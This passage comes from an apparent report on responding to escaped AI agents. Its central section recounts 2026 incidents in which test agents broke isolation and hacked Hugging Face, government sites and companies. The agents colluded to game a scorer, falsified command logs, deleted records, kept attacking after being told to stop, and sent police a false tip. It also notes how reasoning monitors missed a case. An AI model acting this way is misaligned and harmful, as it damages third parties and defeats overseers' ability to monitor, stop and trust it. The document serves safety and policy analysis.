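Most infections disappeared without the quarantine. Mirai usually lives only in a device's working memory, so switching the device off and on removes it. Çetin and colleagues confirmed this by infecting seven devices and restarting them, but six were reinfected within an hour, one in under two minutes. Yet in an earlier part of the study, only 5% of 97 quarantined customers were reinfected in the following five months. The researchers could not explain the difference.

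At 0.18 a day, removal is a little too slow to stop an agent that would otherwise double every three days. R would be about 1.3, and the number of copies would still double every two weeks. The 40 customers are too few to show whether removal is fast enough, since the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 97%, or 0.11 to 0.26 removals per copy a day.

The daily rate also assumes a steady decline, but most real removals came early. Half of the quarantined customers were clean within 26 hours, and 88% within five days. Infections lasted roughly three days on average if only the first two weeks are counted, but 8% of the customers were still infected after that. If they stayed infected for another week, the average would be about 3.6 days and R would be 0.8. If they stayed infected for another two months, R would be about 1.8. Whether the population grew or shrank would therefore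 depend on how long about three of the 40 customers stayed infected.

The quarantine could reduce R even before anyone cleaned a device, because a copy cut off from most of the internet has little chance to spread. But the researchers started counting when the provider sent its notice, and a device might have been infected for some time before that.

A more serious limitation is that the provider did not know about most of the infections. It relied on a daily list of infected addresses, which covered about 10% of those the researchers found through their own monitoring. Suppose that a provider quarantines 10% of an agent's copies at the rate in the table, and the others disappear at the rate for uninformed customers. The average copy would then last 9.9 days, and R for an agent doubling every three days would be about 2.3. In this case, the provider would gain more from a more complete list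 than from a stricter quarantine.

AI agents might be harder to clean up than Mirai in one way. An agent has to store its weights somewhere, and if it can set itself to start when the device does, switching the device off and on will not remove it. The owner might have to wipe the device or throw it away, as one of Çetin's customers claimed to have done. But a large model would noticeably slow the device down, whereas Mirai often did not.

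Providers also have little reason to do this work. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, and some complained that they couldn't run their businesses. The provider pays for those calls, but most of the benefit goes to people the infected devices would otherwise have attacked. Çetin and colleagues expected this to make it hard to extend quarantines to other providers. A government could require quarantines, but only from providers in its own country.

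Mirai survived because its source code was public and criminals kept making new versions. It remained one of the most common kinds of malware on household devices for years. The study shows only that one provider could quickly remove it from its own customers' devices, which is much less than removing every copy.

### Conficker's long tail

Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in late 2008, had spread to several million by the following year. Microsoft had already released a patch for the weakness the worm first exploited. A group of companies and researchers took control of the internet addresses that were meant to send orders to infected computers, and the worm's makers abandoned it. Six years after that takeover, nearly a million computers were still infected.

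If six million computers were infected at the start, the number would have fallen by an average of only 0.08% a day, a rate of 0.0008. The quarantine's rate was 0.18, more than 200 times faster, although the Conficker figure is net of new infections. Several countries ran national campaigns to clean up infected machines, but research cited by Çetin and colleagues found no clear effect on Conficker.

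The copies that survive longest tend to be on machines that nobody looks after. Responders can remove the first 90% of the copies quickly, then find the rest on machines whose owners don't read warnings or on equipment that nobody remembers installing. The average removal rate then falls even though responders are working just as hard. If the remaining copies can still spread, R may climb back above 1.

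Conficker did little harm in those later years because its copies needed orders and never received them. An AI agent that carries its own model and instructions would keep running even if it were cut off from its makers. The Conficker defence would therefore work best against agents that depend on a rented model or a few central machines.

### Shutting down everything

Officials have little guidance on what to do if these measures fail. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that far more work has gone into preventing AI systems from escaping human control than into responding once they have. He proposes a response plan that combines measures against the system itself with preparations that would help infrastructure and institutions withstand it.

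In November 2025 Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, examined three drastic ways to counter a rogue AI system that had spread around the world. He looked at options that the United States could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach: nuclear explosions high above the Earth, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that attack the rogue system. He presents the work as preliminary. All three have uncertain chances of success and could do great damage.

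A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage power grids and electronics over a wide area. The pulse would affect hospital computers as well as those running the agent. Some copies would probably survive on protected equipment or disconnected drives, so the country that launched the weapons might do enormous harm without destroying every copy. It would also have to persuade other nuclear powers that it was not attacking them.

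An internet shutdown would do less permanent damage, but no single control could turn off the whole internet. Çetin and colleagues found Mirai in more than 21,000 separately run networks in 232 countries and territories. Copies could keep spreading in any networks that the shutdown missed.

Even a complete internet shutdown would only stop copies from spreading between machines. People would still have to remove the existing ones. With 10,000 copies and no new ones, removing 18% of the remainder each day would take about 51 days to bring the expected number below one. At the removal rate for Mirai customers who received no warning, it would take about 96 days. Few governments would keep the internet off for that long, and responders would have to work without it. If the internet came back too early, the last few copies could start spreading again.

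A tool that hunts the agent would act faster than people could, and might find copies they had missed. It would need access to millions of machines whose owners had not agreed to this, and if it spread by copying itself, it would be another self-copying program outside containment. In 2003, an unknown programmer released a similar tool, a worm called Welchia, which removed an earlier worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It also generated so much traffic that it disrupted the networks it spread through. An AI tool could cause less disruption, but its developers would have to contain it as well, probably after very little testing.

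More limited measures would do less damage. Model suppliers can block accounts, hosting companies can switch off rented machines, and internet providers can quarantine customers. These measures work better if companies have agreed beforehand who can order them and how quickly they must act. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also urge governments and developers to make systems secure from the start, which would leave fewer machines for an agent to take over.

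Officials may have to work out who or what is behind an attack before they respond. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as senior American security officials and had to recommend a response to the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. If the United States mistook a rogue agent for a foreign government's weapon, it might retaliate against a country whose help it needed to remove the copies.

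## What happened when AI agents left their test environments in 2026?

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. The company stopped the attack, concluded that an autonomous AI agent was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. It still did not know who was responsible when it made the attack public on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack while taking a test.

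This is the best documented of several cases in 2026 in which AI agents left a test environment and got into other people's computers. In Sourbut's terms, the agents broke out and broke in, but they don't seem to have made a full escape.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was a research model it never meant to release. The agents worked in isolated environments, with some safeguards switched off so the results would show their full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those may be impossible, but many agents kept trying anyway and looked for ways to cheat.

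About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files from 8 to 13 July and found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI emphasizes the agents' search for the answers more. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test rather than stay outside their test environments.

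OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. In its August technical report, OpenAI says that agents had found an unauthorised route to the internet by 26 May, and that an internal team noticed some of this activity at around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared software service, and the next day investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses it had found, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

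The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. In under 13 hours the agents went from running code in one small part of the company's systems to having administrator-level access across several. They collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. By then many of the agents had stopped because a large share of two batches of test runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own models until a week after it had ended.

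On 19 July, agents that were attacking OpenAI itself set off an alarm. While investigating it, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different model from the one that led the attack. They regained administrator access with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, so an escape can make the next one easier even after every agent involved has stopped. Training can have a similar effect. OpenAI had trained the research model when agents could already exchange messages through the shared service. Within days of OpenAI restricting that service in early July, the model's agents found another way to use it as a message board.

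OpenAI took nine days to find and shut down everything that was running, even though the models ran on its own machines. Responders stopped the active tests on 20 July and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July they had reported shutting down everything that used the research model or closely related models. They then found another version, which they shut down on 29 July.

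Some of the harm was permanent, because the agents had copied private data from Hugging Face and put some of it in public repositories, where other people might have downloaded it. The copied data included an encrypted copy of material from another hacking test, and that test may be less useful if the material has spread.

Investigators also had to work with records that some agents had tried to falsify. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, some of the commands shown were different from the ones the agent had run. OpenAI reports that the tampering it observed never affected the logs its monitors see, though OpenAI may have been describing different runs. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts.

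### The Medicare portal and other government sites

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the Australian government said the agent had not reached any personal information. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it.

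The day after Albanese's announcement, OpenAI said that its agents had also interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no evidence that they had compromised any. Transluce, an outside research laboratory that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's agents had apparently tried and failed to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. It also found failed attacks in May and June on Library and Archives Canada, but could not confidently link them to OpenAI.

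### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, other developers reported similar cases. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during hacking tests. It had found these incidents, which involved six test runs, by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that the scan had missed, from runs that also had internet access. They included a fourth incident, which involved a single run from January.

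Anthropic then ran a much wider search, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), of about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. This suggests that incidents this severe were rare, although the result depends on how well a Claude model can judge the conduct of other Claude models.

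All four incidents came from exercises that one outside company had built. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but someone had set up the environment wrongly and it was connected. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work each, and the results differed a good deal:

| Model | What it did outside | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, then used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database | Run ended, found later |
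| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for the fictional target, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records | Runs ended, found later |
| Internal research model | Broke into third parties' accounts | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort the task | Run ended, found later |

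The research model stopped partly by luck. When Anthropic restarted the run from various points, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had often written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had revised this view. Mythos 5 had strong evidence that the internet was real, and making that evidence clearer in reruns did little to change the model's behavior. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

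Both explanations seem right. A correctly isolated environment would have prevented all four incidents, and a more careful model would have caused less harm in a badly isolated one. But Mythos 5's reasoning also makes detection harder. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event on the three incidents it announced in July. They missed the Mythos 5 case because they classified everything as simulated, based on the model's account. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

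Meta disclosed on 5 August that a wrongly configured test had let one of its models reach the internet and hack another company. Google confirmed on 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. The start-up Irregular ran both tests, and its spokesperson said that Meta's case involved the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed.

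METR also examined its own evaluations and reported at the end of August that a first scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It promised a fuller account (METR, 2026). It agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from other periods. That investigation is separate from METR's report of 5 November on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

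### Findings from October

Anthropic published more cases on 9 October, most of them minor. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked it as spam, and no investigator received it. In a more serious case, Claude Mythos Preview was doing a scientific analysis when a university's online tool stopped working, so it exploited a flaw in the site and ran the calculation on the university's server. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic decided to cut internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

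Two weeks later AISI and Anthropic published their findings on the July attempt, mentioned earlier, to get malware into a real open-source project. Mythos 5 made the attempt during an AISI test. It invented identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer, but the attack failed. AISI found that the model often continued even after testers told it that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of reruns from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. People can't rely on telling a model like this to stop, so they need to be able to switch it off.

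### How long the escapes went unrecognised

| Event | Date | Later event | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | From 11 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its agents, 20 July | 9 days |
| Claude sends a false tip to the police | 18 July | Anthropic informs the police, 8 October | 82 days |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare site | 18 June | Albanese announces it, 24 September | 98 days |
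| Suspected AI agents attack the Canadian site | From 28 May | Transluce tells the Canadian government, 28 September | 123 days |
| Gemini hacks three companies | May | Google confirms it, 18 September | About 4 months |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into third parties | January | Anthropic finds it, August | About 7 months |

Only the first and last rows show how long a developer took to discover what its own agents had done. The other rows show the time until someone informed the victim or the public, and the developer may have known for some time by then.

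Most of these escapes probably ended within hours or days, when the test run finished, long before anyone recognised what had happened. They therefore provide little evidence of how well a response would have worked. The same is true of the two SARS infections in Beijing that only antibody tests revealed.

Delays like these would matter far more if an agent could copy itself. Suppose one copy had been left running outside the test environment and the number had doubled every three days. After nine days there would have been eight copies, and people might have found them all. Doubling at that rate for 98 days would have produced almost seven billion, so the agent would have run out of suitable machines long before anyone began to look.

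### No sign of a full escape

The developers' accounts of these incidents don't describe any model's weights leaving the company or any model continuing to run on somebody else's hardware. OpenAI's agents did put a small program on Hugging Face's systems that fetched orders and returned results. Like Conficker's copies, it could do little once the orders stopped. The agents also passed traffic through a customer's rented space at a cloud company, but the models that controlled them still ran at OpenAI.

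This conclusion depends mostly on the developers' own statements. Wijk and colleagues focused on the week ending 13 July. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, and their scope excluded the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. That attack is especially important because an agent that controls part of its developer's systems is much closer to the weights than one that has broken into another company. After the attack, OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage.

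If the accounts are right, the escapes were like a prisoner's, because the developer could end each one by stopping the model in one place. This was easier than catching a prisoner in one respect, since the developer had to search the outside world only for what the agents had left there, not for the model itself. That helped little while nobody knew that anything had escaped.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

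A bill in the US Congress would require developers to keep the power to switch off their models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before OpenAI or Hugging Face had said anything publicly about the attack, although press reports have linked the bill to it.

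U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems whose computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to be able to stop the system running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

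The bill would cover incidents such as a system interfering with an order to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage through conduct that its developer did not intend. It would also cover a system pursuing goals that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. If the department determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order the company to respond, up to a full shutdown. The company could appeal but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* reports that the bill would also make developers legally responsible for harm their software causes, but the bill's text only penalises breaking its own rules.

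The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test involving an unreleased OpenAI model. A lawyer could argue that a test is no longer structured once the agents are inside another company's systems. The bill's definition of red-teaming, which requires a controlled environment, would support that argument, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". This gap is important because tests are where developers deliberately switch off safeguards, and most of the break-ins described here started in one.

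By 26 November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Republican representative, also supports a kill-switch requirement. Senator John Kennedy, another Republican, wants the companies to control the switch and the government to stay out of it. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has said a switch is "not enough" and that developers should monitor their models continuously. The delays in noticing escapes in 2026 support his view, since a company can't use a switch to stop an escape it doesn't know about.

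The bill's timing suits escapes that don't need a quick response. If an agent doubled every three days, one copy could become 32 within the 15 days a company would have to report the escape. The department could also use its emergency power only after an incident, although under the bill it would consider rules for slowing or suspending a system when there is credible evidence of a risk.

The power to shut a model down works only on machines that the developer controls. Even if the developer fully obeyed a shutdown order, that would not stop copies run from stolen or published weights, or copies the model had already made of itself elsewhere. The bill tells the department to consider how developers make weights available when it decides whom to cover, but that would not let a developer shut down other people's copies. The clause on unauthorised access to weights is therefore one of the most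 useful in the bill, because it could bring in the government while the model is still on the developer's machines.

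## How reliable must containment be if an escape cannot be undone?

A prison service can accept a certain rate of escapes because each one ends. A government that licenses laboratories to hold a pandemic virus has to consider escapes that cannot be undone. If the first of these does most of the harm, the government needs to limit the chance that one ever happens.

### The chance of at least one escape

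Let p be the probability that one facility has an escape in one year. The facility gets through the year without one with probability 1 − p. If one facility's luck doesn't affect another's, the chance that n facilities all get through T years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself nT times. So:

chance of at least one escape = 1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

The product nT is the number of facility-years, where a facility-year is one facility operating for one year. Fifty facilities operating for 30 years give 1,500 facility-years.

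| Chance of an escape per facility-year | Chance of at least one in 1,500 facility-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.15% |

Someone who worked for 40 years at a laboratory with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape each year would have a 96% chance of never seeing one. She could reasonably think the laboratory was safe, yet 50 such laboratories would probably have at least one escape within 30 years.

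A government that starts from the total risk it will accept can turn the formula round:

largest allowed p = 1 − (1 − total risk)^(1/(nT))

For 50 facilities, 30 years and a total risk of 1%, p is about 6.7 in a million, or one escape per 150,000 facility-years. When the risks are this small, dividing 1% by the 1,500 facility-years gives almost the same answer.

The choice of 1% as the total does not follow from the mathematics. If an irreversible escape would do harm equal to 1,000 times the value of all the facilities' work, a government that considers only expected harm and benefit should accept a total risk of at most 0.1%, and p falls to 0.67 in a million.

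The cheapest way to meet a limit may be to have fewer facilities. Two laboratories officially hold smallpox. If only those two are counted, each could have an annual escape risk of about 1 in 6,000, and the total risk over 30 years would still be 1%.

Thirty years is an arbitrary stopping point too, since the facilities will still hold the virus in year 31. If p stays at 6.7 in a million, 50 facilities reach a total risk of about 10% after 300 years, and the total keeps rising towards 100%. To hold it at 1% for ever, they have to keep reducing p. If they halved p every ten years, they could start at about 13 in a million, twice the constant level that keeps the total at 1% over 30 years.

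The formula also assumes that facilities fail independently. In 2026, though, the same fault in one contractor's tests let both Anthropic's and Meta's models reach the internet. For a given p, shared faults make any escape less likely, because escapes bunch together. But several may then happen at once, and a virus is much less likely to die out after ten escapes than after one.

### The least careful facility

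Real facilities vary in how careful they are. When the risks are small, the total risk of an escape is roughly the sum of the facilities' annual risks multiplied by the number of years, so one bad facility can add more risk than all the others combined.

Suppose 49 laboratories each have an annual risk of 1 in a million and the fiftieth has 1 in 1,000. The total risk over 30 years is 3.1%, and about 95% of it comes from the fiftieth. If the other 49 eliminated their risk, the total would fall only to 3.0%. If the fiftieth reduced its annual risk to 1 in 10,000, still 100 times the risk at each of the others, the total would fall to 0.45%.

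A regulator with a limited budget should therefore look for the worst facility before tightening the rules for the best. But the facilities it most needs to inspect probably won't volunteer for inspection. Even if 49 out of 50 laboratories adopted a voluntary standard, nearly all the risk could remain at the one that did not.

For model weights, everyone who holds a copy counts as a facility. LLaMA and the Mistral model seem to have leaked through outsiders who had permission to use them. If a developer with excellent security shares its weights with 20 customers, it adds 20 facilities, some of which may protect the weights no better than their other software.

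### Credit for luck and for a good response

So far the calculation treats every escape as irreversible. If only some of them are, the facilities can be less reliable:

allowed p ≈ total risk / (nT × share of escapes that become irreversible)

If responders stop 90% of escapes, the allowance becomes ten times larger, or 67 in a million. Some escapes would also die out unaided, an estimated 84% for a virus with an R of 2 that spreads as unevenly as SARS. If responders then stop 90% of the remaining 16%, only 1.6% of escapes become irreversible, and the allowance rises to about 4 in 10,000, more than 60 times the original.

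A government that takes all of this credit accepts a 47% chance that at least one of its 50 laboratories will have an escape within 30 years, so it needs to be right about the response.

It is also easy to count the same success twice. Some of the tiny outbreaks that the response stopped in Merler's Rotterdam simulation would have ended anyway. If 90 out of 100 escapes end, luck may have ended 84 of them and responders only six. Ten escapes still continue, so the allowance is ten times larger than if none had ended. Multiplying that tenfold gain by a separate sixfold gain for luck would count the 84 twice and wrongly give about 60.

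Undetected escapes further limit how much a response can increase the allowance for escapes. If responders never notice 5% of the escapes that would take hold, even a perfect response to the rest can multiply the allowance by at most 20.

The size of the credit depends heavily on the pathogen and on the point at which an outbreak becomes irreversible. The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012), a report on bringing rocks back from Mars, draws on simulations made for a high-containment laboratory in Boston. Each run began with one infection that nobody had noticed or reported, and then included a response with vaccines, drugs and isolation.

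| | Infects at least one other person | Reaches 100 cases | Reaches 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 38% | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| 1918 influenza | 62% | 28% | 4% |
| Ebola | 62% | 0.03% | Not given |

If an outbreak becomes irreversible at 1,000 cases, the allowance is 500 times larger for a SARS laboratory and 25 times larger for an influenza laboratory. If it becomes irreversible at 100 cases, the allowance is about 11 times larger for SARS and 4 times larger for influenza. The influenza results look optimistic because no run reached 10,000 cases, whereas Merler and colleagues found that a response would often fail against a virus like the 1918 one.

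A developer can claim almost none of this credit for leaked weights, because a file doesn't die out as an infection can, and a search can't show that every copy is gone. If, in one theft out of 20, responders caught the thief before he made another copy, the allowance would rise from 6.7 to about 7.1 in a million. Cutting off a transfer halfway prevents an escape, but p is already lower because of it, so a developer can't count it again as part of the response.

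Containment might not need to be as reliable for a self-copying agent, since its copies can die out by chance and people can remove them. But nobody has seen enough real outbreaks of such agents to say how far the requirement could be relaxed, and a prudent developer would relax it very little.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Irreversibility can justify caution even when the average outcome looks good, because people who wait may learn something that changes their minds while they can still act on it. Two economics papers gave this reason. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows what it would be worth preserved. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

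In a small two-period example, a government must decide whether a company may publish a model's weights. Publishing now brings a benefit of 4 units in the first period. In the second period, there is a 70% chance that the model brings another 10 units and a 30% chance that criminals find a way to misuse it, for a loss of 20. Tests will show which outcome will occur before the second period begins.

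| Decision | First period | Second period (average) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 4 | 7 − 6 = 1 | 5 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then publish whatever the tests show | 0 | 7 − 6 = 1 | 1 |
| Wait, then publish only if the tests are good | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Waiting for the tests is better than publishing now, though an official who looked only at averages might publish now because that is better than never publishing. Waiting gives up the 4 units of benefit from the first period, but the information from the tests adds 6 units to the value of waiting. Economists call those 6 units the quasi-option value.

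If the company could withdraw the weights, publishing now would be the better choice. It could collect the 4 units and withdraw the model if the tests were bad, for an average total of 11. The uncertainty is the same in both cases, so the reason to wait is that publication cannot be undone.

The government in this example is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a loss of 20 as exactly twice as bad as a loss of 10. Henry showed that even risk-neutral planners make too many irreversible decisions if they replace an uncertain future with its average.

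An escape removes everyone's choice about whether to take an irreversible step. Suppose the weights leak just before the tests finish. The government loses 6 units, because the second period is then worth 1 unit on average instead of 7. This loss is easy to miss because the average is still positive, which makes the leak look slightly beneficial. The government in Australia lost its choice in the same way when the rabbit virus escaped.

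The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out that option value exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the tests in the example could never settle the question, waiting would be worth 1 and publishing now would be worth 5. The value of waiting therefore depends heavily on whether anyone will do research during the delay, and whether that research can answer the question without the release. Safety testers can find out what a model is able to do, but they are less likely to foresee what thousands of strangers will think of doing with it.

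The case for waiting also depends on what would be lost by delay. In Bernanke (1980), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of delay exceeds the value of the information it would gain by waiting. If the first-period benefit in the example were 8 instead of 4, publishing now would be right. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

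### Sunstein's two principles

Sunstein turned this reasoning into a rule for regulators in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who know little about how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. In the example, the government pays 4 units for an option worth 6. A laboratory buys the same kind of option when it pays for better filters while scientists find out whether a new virus spreads between people.

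In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein recommends special precautions against the worst outcomes, whether or not anyone will learn more by waiting. One reason is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of an enormous loss. A 1% chance of ten million deaths means 100,000 expected deaths, but it may get less attention than a certain loss of 10,000 lives. Sunstein adds that politicians may delay without good reason when precautions cost money now and the benefits come much later.

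He also relies on the distinction between risk, where people can estimate the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they can't. With a known risk, a planner can multiply the harm by its probability and compare the result with the cost of prevention. Under uncertainty the planner can't do this calculation, and it becomes more reasonable to choose the plan whose worst outcome is least bad.

Both principles support spending more on containment than an average would justify, but neither specifies how much more. A regulator still has to decide whether p should be one in 10,000 or one in a million.

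### Numbers that regulators have chosen

Several fields have had to settle on a number. The figures below look comparable, but they are probabilities of quite different things.

| | Limit or target | Probability of what | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars samples | 1 in a million | Release of one unsterilised particle | Mission, over 100 years |
| Certain engineered organisms | 1 in 100 million | Survival or transfer of the inserted DNA in a test | Cell or virus particle |
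| Existing nuclear reactors | 1 in 10,000 | Damage to the core | Reactor-year |
| Existing nuclear reactors | 1 in 100,000 | Large release of radioactivity | Reactor-year |
| British nuclear sites | 1 in 100,000, ideally 1 in 10 million | Accident that kills 100 or more people | Site-year |
| Large aircraft | 1 in a billion | One particular catastrophic failure | Flight hour |

*2025 ESF MSR study* (Stoll, 2026) sets out the European Space Agency's rule for Mars samples. Over the first 100 years after the samples leave Mars, the chance that a single unsterilised particle at least 0.01 micrometres across gets into the Earth's environment must be no more than one in a million. Spread evenly, that is one in 100 million a year, nearly 700 times stricter than the 6.7 in a million worked out above, but much of the risk may fall on the day of landing.

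The one-in-a-million limit applies to the chance that a particle escapes. An escaped particle could do serious damage only if it carried something alive that survived on Earth, multiplied, spread, and then caused disease or displaced other species. The European Science Foundation's experts thought this sequence unlikely but saw no way to calculate its probability, so they set a limit on the probability of escape, which engineers can calculate. If an escaped particle had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing serious harm, the total risk would be one in a billion.

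The foundation also traced "one in a million" to a US government notice of 1973 that treated risks that small as essentially zero. Other regulators copied the figure, apparently without much expert discussion. Some apply it to the lifetime risk of cancer and others to the risk of death in a single year. The foundation found the number almost impossible to justify but kept it, partly because governments and the public already accept it. According to Stoll, a 2025 review also kept it, calling it a "practical convention". The reviewers thought that recent pandemics might have changed what risks people will accept, and that confirming signs of life on Mars before the samples came back should prompt an immediate rethink.

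**Engineered organisms.** *Appendix I. Biological Containment*, in an older edition of the US National Institutes of Health's guidelines, covers bacteria weakened so that they would struggle to live outside a laboratory. Under test conditions designed to resemble nature, it allows no more than one cell in 100 million to preserve the inserted DNA, either by surviving or by passing it to another organism. When a virus carries the DNA, the limit applies to virus particles.

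The limit of one in 100 million is numerically a hundred times lower than the Mars limit, but it applies to each cell, and a litre of dense culture can contain a trillion bacteria. If somebody spilled that litre, up to 10,000 cells could survive without exceeding the limit. The limit covers only how well the organism has been weakened, so the rest of the containment depends on the laboratory's walls and procedures. The April 2024 edition of the NIH guidelines still lists the certified systems but notes that many experiments with these species are now exempt.

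**Nuclear reactors.** The International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the two reactor targets in the table and made both ten times stricter for future plants. The target for large releases is the closer equivalent to a limit on escapes, because a containment building should keep the radioactivity inside even if the core is damaged.

Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, found in a survey of more than 20 organisations that national rules for nuclear reactors differ a good deal. The Netherlands limits the frequency of core damage to 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year. The United States has an objective of 1 in 10,000, while the regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no number. Countries also disagree about what makes a release "large". Some specify a quantity of radioactive caesium, and others go by whether people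 would have to leave their homes for a long time.

Many of these figures are objectives rather than legal limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has said that its safety goals are not meant for deciding whether to license a particular plant.

These targets allow quite a lot of failure worldwide. If 400 reactors ran for 30 years and each exactly met the target for existing plants, the chance of at least one damaged core would be about 70%, and the chance of at least one large release would be about 11%. A government might tolerate that risk for contamination that weakens as it spreads, but it would be a strange standard for a virus that could reach every country.

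The aviation figure has the best evidence. European regulators started from the historical record of about one serious accident per million flight hours, a tenth of them caused by the aircraft's own systems. For new designs, they set a total of one system-caused accident per ten million flight hours, assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and allotted each a hundredth of that total. This is the same method as dividing 1% among 1,500 facility-years. But a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year could still have five such accidents annually, and regulators had a historical record only because many aircraft had already crashed.

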